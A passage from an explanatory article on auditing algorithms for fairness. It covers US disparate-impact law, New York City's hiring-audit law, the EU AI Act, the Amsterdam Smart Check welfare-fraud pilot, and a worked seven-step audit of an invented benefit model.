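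This position rests on a different view of disparities. The office treats them as evidence from which a court may infer *intentional* discrimination, much as Fleisher treats a failed criterion as evidence of unfairness. On that view, a plausible business reason undercuts the inference. In Griggs, however, the Supreme Court found the company liable even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that Griggs involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and that later decisions require a narrower reading. Its strongest support is the Supreme Court's 2015 warning that liability based on statistics alone could raise serious constitutional questions. But the three-step test already requires more than statistics, so that warning doesn't by itself show that the employer's burden must be so light.

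Agencies have acted on the opinion:

- OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules while still requiring job-related selection. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, which expects a limited effect on private employers.
- The EEOC voted on 28 October to rescind its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect.
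- The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, which noted that no final rule had yet appeared. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review.

The Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements are handled separately. On 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office extended its approval of them to June 2029, as the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) reported.

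Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the federal text that contains the four-fifths rule but wouldn't change the statute. According to the EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, the commission's power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts either. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain. An applicant could therefore still sue an employer who stops checking selection rates because federal agencies have lost interest. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

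### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies the same kind of ratio to hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

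If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The summary lists the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants, and the source of the data. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

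The scoring rate can miss the disparity that affects applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them are men, it interviews 18% of the men and 2% of the women, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.34 and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, compare error rates or check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. In some circumstances it can use data pooled from several employers, so the published ratio may describe other companies' applicants. The ratio gives a rejected applicant a starting point, but not the evidence about job-relatedness and alternatives that would decide a Title VII case.

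### What the EU's AI Act asks of developers

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets data requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers, the companies or agencies that develop these systems or have them developed, must examine training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

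None of this names a fairness metric or a cut-off. The Act's list of technical documentation includes the metrics a provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", so a provider has to disclose its choice but can make it freely. The Act leaves technical detail to European standards, and the standards bodies have been drafting one on bias. An older international report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, describes several common metrics, including demographic parity and equalized odds, without making any compulsory. If the provider of the benefit model documented that the model passes predictive parity, and a critic replied that the provider should have compared false positive rates, Article 10 wouldn't settle the disagreement.

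The 2024 text of the Act applied Article 10 to uses such as hiring and benefits from 2 August 2026, later than its bans on certain practices (February 2025) and its duties for general-purpose models (August 2025). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Article 10 date, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so anyone who cites Article 10 as a binding duty needs to check which timetable governs the system.

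In the meantime, EU equality law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Its directives have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

### Do some metrics preserve old inequalities?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that this body of law fits some metrics better than others. They call a metric *bias preserving* if a model that predicts the recorded outcomes perfectly will always pass it. Equalized odds and predictive parity are both bias preserving. Demographic parity is *bias transforming*, because a perfect predictor fails it whenever the recorded base rates differ between groups.

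They read EU equality law as aiming at substantive equality, which means both treating people alike today and reducing inequalities caused by past discrimination. A bias-preserving metric takes the recorded outcomes as its neutral starting point, so a model can pass while reproducing any discrimination those outcomes reflect.

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on past promotions. Of 100 men and 100 women, 40 of each deserved promotion, but managers promoted all 40 of those men and only 20 of those women. A model that predicted promotions perfectly would pick 40 men and 20 women. It would make no errors against the record, so it would pass equalized odds and predictive parity, but its impact ratio would be 0.5.

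Wachter and her co-authors want anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric for decisions that could perpetuate old inequalities to justify that choice, though they don't claim such metrics are always unlawful. They favor *conditional demographic disparity*, which measures how much larger a group's share of the people rejected is than its share of the people accepted within each category, such as type of job, and then averages the differences.

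One reply is that the problem in the promotion example is the label rather than the metric. If the employer compares the model's picks with the quality of people's work, the true positive rate is 100% for men and 50% for women, so equalized odds shows the bias. Replacing the label would also fix the model, as it largely did for the health-cost algorithm.

This reply works when someone can find a better label, but it doesn't help with the hiring committee, where the women really did lack experience because of earlier discrimination. Decisions based on a correct record of who is qualified will still reflect that discrimination, and equal error rates won't reveal it. Here Wachter and her co-authors are more convincing, at least in arguing that selection rates should be measured first. Error rates are still relevant, because an employer may try to justify the disadvantage under EU law, and how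 accurately its method identifies qualified people bears on whether the method is appropriate.

### What an auditor can infer from compliance

An impact ratio above 0.8 doesn't show that a tool treats qualified people alike. The tool could select men and women at the same rate while choosing qualified men and unqualified women, which is also Hardt and colleagues' first objection to demographic parity.

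An auditor also can't conclude from a failed fairness metric that a tool is unlawful. Even a very low impact ratio doesn't show whether the employer can justify the practice or whether a better alternative exists. Answering those questions requires evidence about the job and about other tools, which an auditor with only predictions and outcomes can't supply.

Legal duties can also change when the model doesn't. The Justice Department's opinion affected how federal agencies would treat a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.7, but the tool selected the same people on 10 June 2026 as it had on 8 June. An auditor who reports that a model complies with the law should therefore name the law, the place and the date, and report the fairness findings separately. Where the law requires a particular metric, the auditor has to calculate it even if another metric better reflects the harm people suffer.

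## What should an auditor do once the results conflict?

Amsterdam began designing a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check in 2019. The city tested the model for bias, repaired it, tried it on real applicants and then dropped it. It also shared its code with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and ran the newsroom's tests on data that privacy law barred the city from sharing, so we can follow how one public body dealt with conflicting metrics.

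### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. To investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases, the city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over that screening. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

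The results for the original model come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A true case here is an application that was worth investigating. The verdicts use a cut-off of 0.1, as in the benefit example.

| Metric | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Verdict at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.0% | 34.6% | Fail |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | Fail |
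| Share of flags that are wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% | Pass |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% | Pass |

The city chose the last metric, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the share of flags that are wrong as too focused on the model's efficiency. It also didn't treat the four-point gap as a pass, since non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

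The false positive share is a questionable match for the city's reason. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to find, so at the same false positive rate it is lower for a group with a higher proportion of true cases. The table's figures imply base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Among applicants with nothing to find, non-Dutch applicants were therefore 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, while the false positive share shows a difference of only 30%. However, as the City of Amsterdam notes in its handbook, an auditor can calculate the false positive share without knowing how many true cases the model missed.

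The city then reweighted the training data. Among true cases, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Before the change, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the two groups' false positive shares were nearly equal.

Other gaps grew after the reweighting. Flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants, and this difference became substantially larger, perhaps because the reweighted model flagged only the clearest cases among non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents also fared worse relative to other applicants, a comparison the city had not made. Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another. There are exceptions, because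 a more accurate model can shrink several gaps at once, but reweighting doesn't add any information about applicants.

### What happened in the pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Comparison | Original model | After reweighting | Pilot | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
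| Dutch and non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch | Dutch |
| Men and women | Men, by 14% | Men, about as before | Women, by 22% | Women |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who had managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

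Part of the problem was probably the threshold. More than half of the training cases were true cases, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model's scores are correct in a population where half the cases are true, and it is then used in one where 7% are. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 in the first population. If nothing else changes, multiplying by 0.07/0.93 gives odds of 0.096 in the second, or a 9% chance. The model would flag many people who had done nothing wrong. Raising the threshold could fix this, but a threshold set too low wouldn't explain why the bias changed direction.

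Chance might explain some of the conflict. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so there might be no real difference. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, also 22% more, the interval would run from 0.3 to 8.5 points, which excludes zero. The original model's gap in false positive rates is harder to dismiss as chance, because the interval would exclude zero with only 52 people with nothing to find in each group. For the gap in the reliability of flags, that would take about 450 flagged people in each group.

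The records have problems too. The city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgment. When it reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce its original training and test split, and some results for the reweighted model differed by more than rounding. Accounts of the pilot also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced them, leaving the city with nothing to compare it to.

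The city stopped Smart Check because the model failed on the city's own chosen metric and didn't work well enough, not because the metrics conflicted. The case shows that passing a test on old data is weak evidence of how a model will treat new applicants, especially if developers adjusted the model to pass. We can't tell from this case whether reweighting caused the reversal, because the applicants and the setting also changed.

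### Seven steps, applied to the benefit model

The invented benefit model has three passes and five failures. Suppose the agency registered the false positive rate as its deciding metric, with a cut-off of 0.1. Its stated reason was that people with valid claims should face the same risk of a needless investigation, regardless of group.

**1. Checking the labels and the sample.** The agency investigates a random sample of unflagged claims, and a second investigator, who doesn't know the claimants' groups, rechecks some of the outcomes. If this showed that a fifth of the "invalid" claims in group A, flagged and unflagged alike, were harmless paperwork mistakes, group A would have 180 wrong flags among 600 valid claims, a false positive rate of 0.30, and only 64% of its flags would be correct. The model would then fail on both predictive parity and false positive rates, so those two metrics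 would no longer conflict. The analysis below assumes the labels are correct.

**2. Put intervals on the gaps.** The table compares each whole interval with the cut-off:

| Metric | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 | Fail |
| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 | Fail |
| Share of unflagged people who are true cases | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 | Fail |
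| Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.15 | Undecided |
| True positive rate | 0 | −0.07 to 0.07 | Pass |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0 | −0.07 to 0.07 | Pass |
| False positive share | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.08 | Pass |

More data might settle the verdict on accuracy, but chance doesn't explain the main conflict. This model would have passed on Amsterdam's metric, shown in the last row, even though group A's share is two and a half times group B's.

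**3. Find the failures that base rates make inevitable.** The benefit model's true positive rate and share of correct flags are the same in both groups, so all its failures come from the difference in base rates. For example,

flag rate = base rate × true positive rate / share of flags that are correct

which gives 0.5 × 0.8/0.8 = 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The auditor has found one difference and shouldn't count it five times.

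**4. The auditor should return to the registered criterion and the harm behind it.** The agency chose the false positive rate to protect people with valid claims, and the model fails that criterion by a clear margin. The agency shouldn't switch to predictive parity just because the model passes it.

**5. Does any pass undercut or outweigh the failure?** The base rates make the gap weaker evidence that the model was built badly. But the agency chose this metric because needless investigations do harm, and neither the base rates nor the pass on predictive parity reduces that harm.

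A model that fails could still be worth using if current practice is worse. Suppose caseworkers find just as many invalid claims but needlessly investigate 150 people in A and 60 in B. The false positive rates would then be 0.30 and 0.075, a gap of 0.225, so the model would be better for both groups. Amsterdam did well to measure its caseworkers' bias before the pilot. When it dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process it had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

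**6. Choose a remedy.** The table compares the options. Its figures for better data, letters and caseworkers are assumptions the agency would have to test.

| Option | Needless investigations, A and B | Invalid claims found | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model as it is | 100 and 40 | 560 | 0.15 |
| Get better data on group A | 50 and 40 | 560 | 0.05 |
| Raise the threshold above 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
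| Investigate a random half of flagged claims | 50 and 20 | 280 | 0.075 |
| Send a letter before investigating | 20 and 8 | 504 | 0.03 |
| Don't deploy, and keep the caseworkers | 150 and 60 | 560 | 0.225 |

Better data, if it exists, would be the best repair. An income record that cleared half of the wrongly flagged people in A would bring the gap within the cut-off without missing any more invalid claims. Raising the threshold would not help, because the model would then flag nobody. Investigating a random half of the flagged claims would also bring the gap within the cut-off, but it would find only half as many invalid claims and leave the false positive rate four times as high in A as in B.

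When a claim is flagged, the letter asks the claimant to explain or correct the suspicious detail, and the agency investigates only if that doesn't settle the matter. The table assumes that letters settle 80% of the valid claims and wrongly clear 10% of the invalid ones. Its last column counts investigations instead of flags. With the letters, 112 fewer people with valid claims are investigated, which is a real reduction because the letter isn't just an investigation under another name. The agency should still measure how long the letters delay payments.

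Given these numbers, the agency should try the letters while it looks for better data. If neither works and the caseworkers do less harm than the model, the agency should not deploy the model.

**7. Record the overruled result and set a date to retest.** The agency should record that the model passed on predictive parity, why that didn't decide the matter, who made the decision, and what evidence would reopen it. Smart Check's bias reversed within months, so the first retest should use live cases from the first few months. If the letters work as assumed, a retest on the same number of claims would give an interval of about 0.01 to 0.05 for the gap. The agency could also decide in advance to suspend the model if nobody has retested it by the agreed date.

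Public records can omit a pilot's findings, as Amsterdam's Algorithm Register does for Smart Check. The register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The same numbers when a flag brings help

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Suppose the benefit agency builds one and gets the same counts. A true case is now someone entitled to welfare who hasn't applied, and the agency offers to help each person it flags with applying.

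The first three steps go as before, although the agency has to check people's entitlement instead of the validity of their claims. The conclusion changes at the fourth step:

| | Flag brings an investigation | Flag brings an offer of help |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Investigating a valid claim | Missing someone who needs help |
| Registered metric | False positive rate: 0.20 and 0.05, fail | False negative rate: 0.20 and 0.20, pass |
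| Main result on the other side | Flags are equally reliable, but this doesn't reduce the harm | False positive rates differ, but an unneeded offer does little harm |
| Decision | Send letters first, then retest | Send the offers, then retest |

The model's failure on false positive rates matters little here because people who are wrongly flagged can ignore the offer. It would matter more if the offer came with a home visit or made officials suspicious of anyone who refused it.

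Another failure deserves more attention because it shows where extra offers would reach the most people who need help. Among people who get no offer, 20% in group A need help, compared with 5% in group B. This gap follows from the base rates and doesn't mean that the model misses a larger share of those in need in group A.

Suppose the agency can afford to lower the threshold to 0.1, which increases the number of offers from 700 to 1,250. The number of people it misses falls from 100 to zero in group A and from 40 to 30 in group B. The false negative rates are now 0 and 0.15, so the model fails the metric the agency registered. Keeping the higher threshold would preserve the pass, but 110 more people who need help would go without it. If the agency has no better use for the money, it should lower the threshold, override its criterion and publish the reason. Registering a criterion stops an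 agency from dropping it for convenience, but the agency can't anticipate every case where following it would leave people worse off.

### What official guidance says

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to addressing this problem directly. The ICO (2023) warns that fairness metrics "are not always mathematically compatible with each other". It tells organizations to analyze how their chosen metrics serve their objectives and which trade-offs they made to protect people. It wants them to settle their approach to bias at the start of a project. It also says that metrics can't by themselves show a system is fair, and that an organization must ask whether it should process the data at all, which leaves open the option not to deploy.

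ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* bases the choice of metric on the context and the applicable law, and cautions that some technical fixes may conflict with British discrimination law. The ICO's earlier advice on trade-offs in general, summarized in Inside Privacy's *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles*, recommends an independent approval process, records kept to an "auditable standard" and regular review. These recommendations fit the seventh step well, and independent approval would be a useful addition to it, since a team that wants to keep its model shouldn't be the one to overrule a failure.

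The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the American standards institute, recommends that organizations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. It also states that aims such as accuracy, privacy and fairness can conflict, and recommends that organizations resolve these trade-offs openly and with good reasons. Like the international report ISO/IEC TR 24027, it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric, so a user whose model passes one metric and fails another still has to choose between them.

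Dutch guidance has multiplied since 2021, and a technical agreement on testing profiling algorithms is in development. But TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far the metrics overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

When results conflict, the City of Amsterdam handbook suggests showing affected people simulated results before choosing a definition of fairness. It lets developers use several definitions for different purposes if they keep the results separate. It also advises them to agree on cut-offs with the people involved, because there is no standard method for setting them.

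However, the handbook gives the wrong formula for equalized odds. The formula divides true positives by all positive predictions, which gives the share of flags that are correct. For the benefit model, that share is 0.80 in both groups, so a developer who followed the formula would report that the model satisfies equalized odds, when it fails by 0.15.
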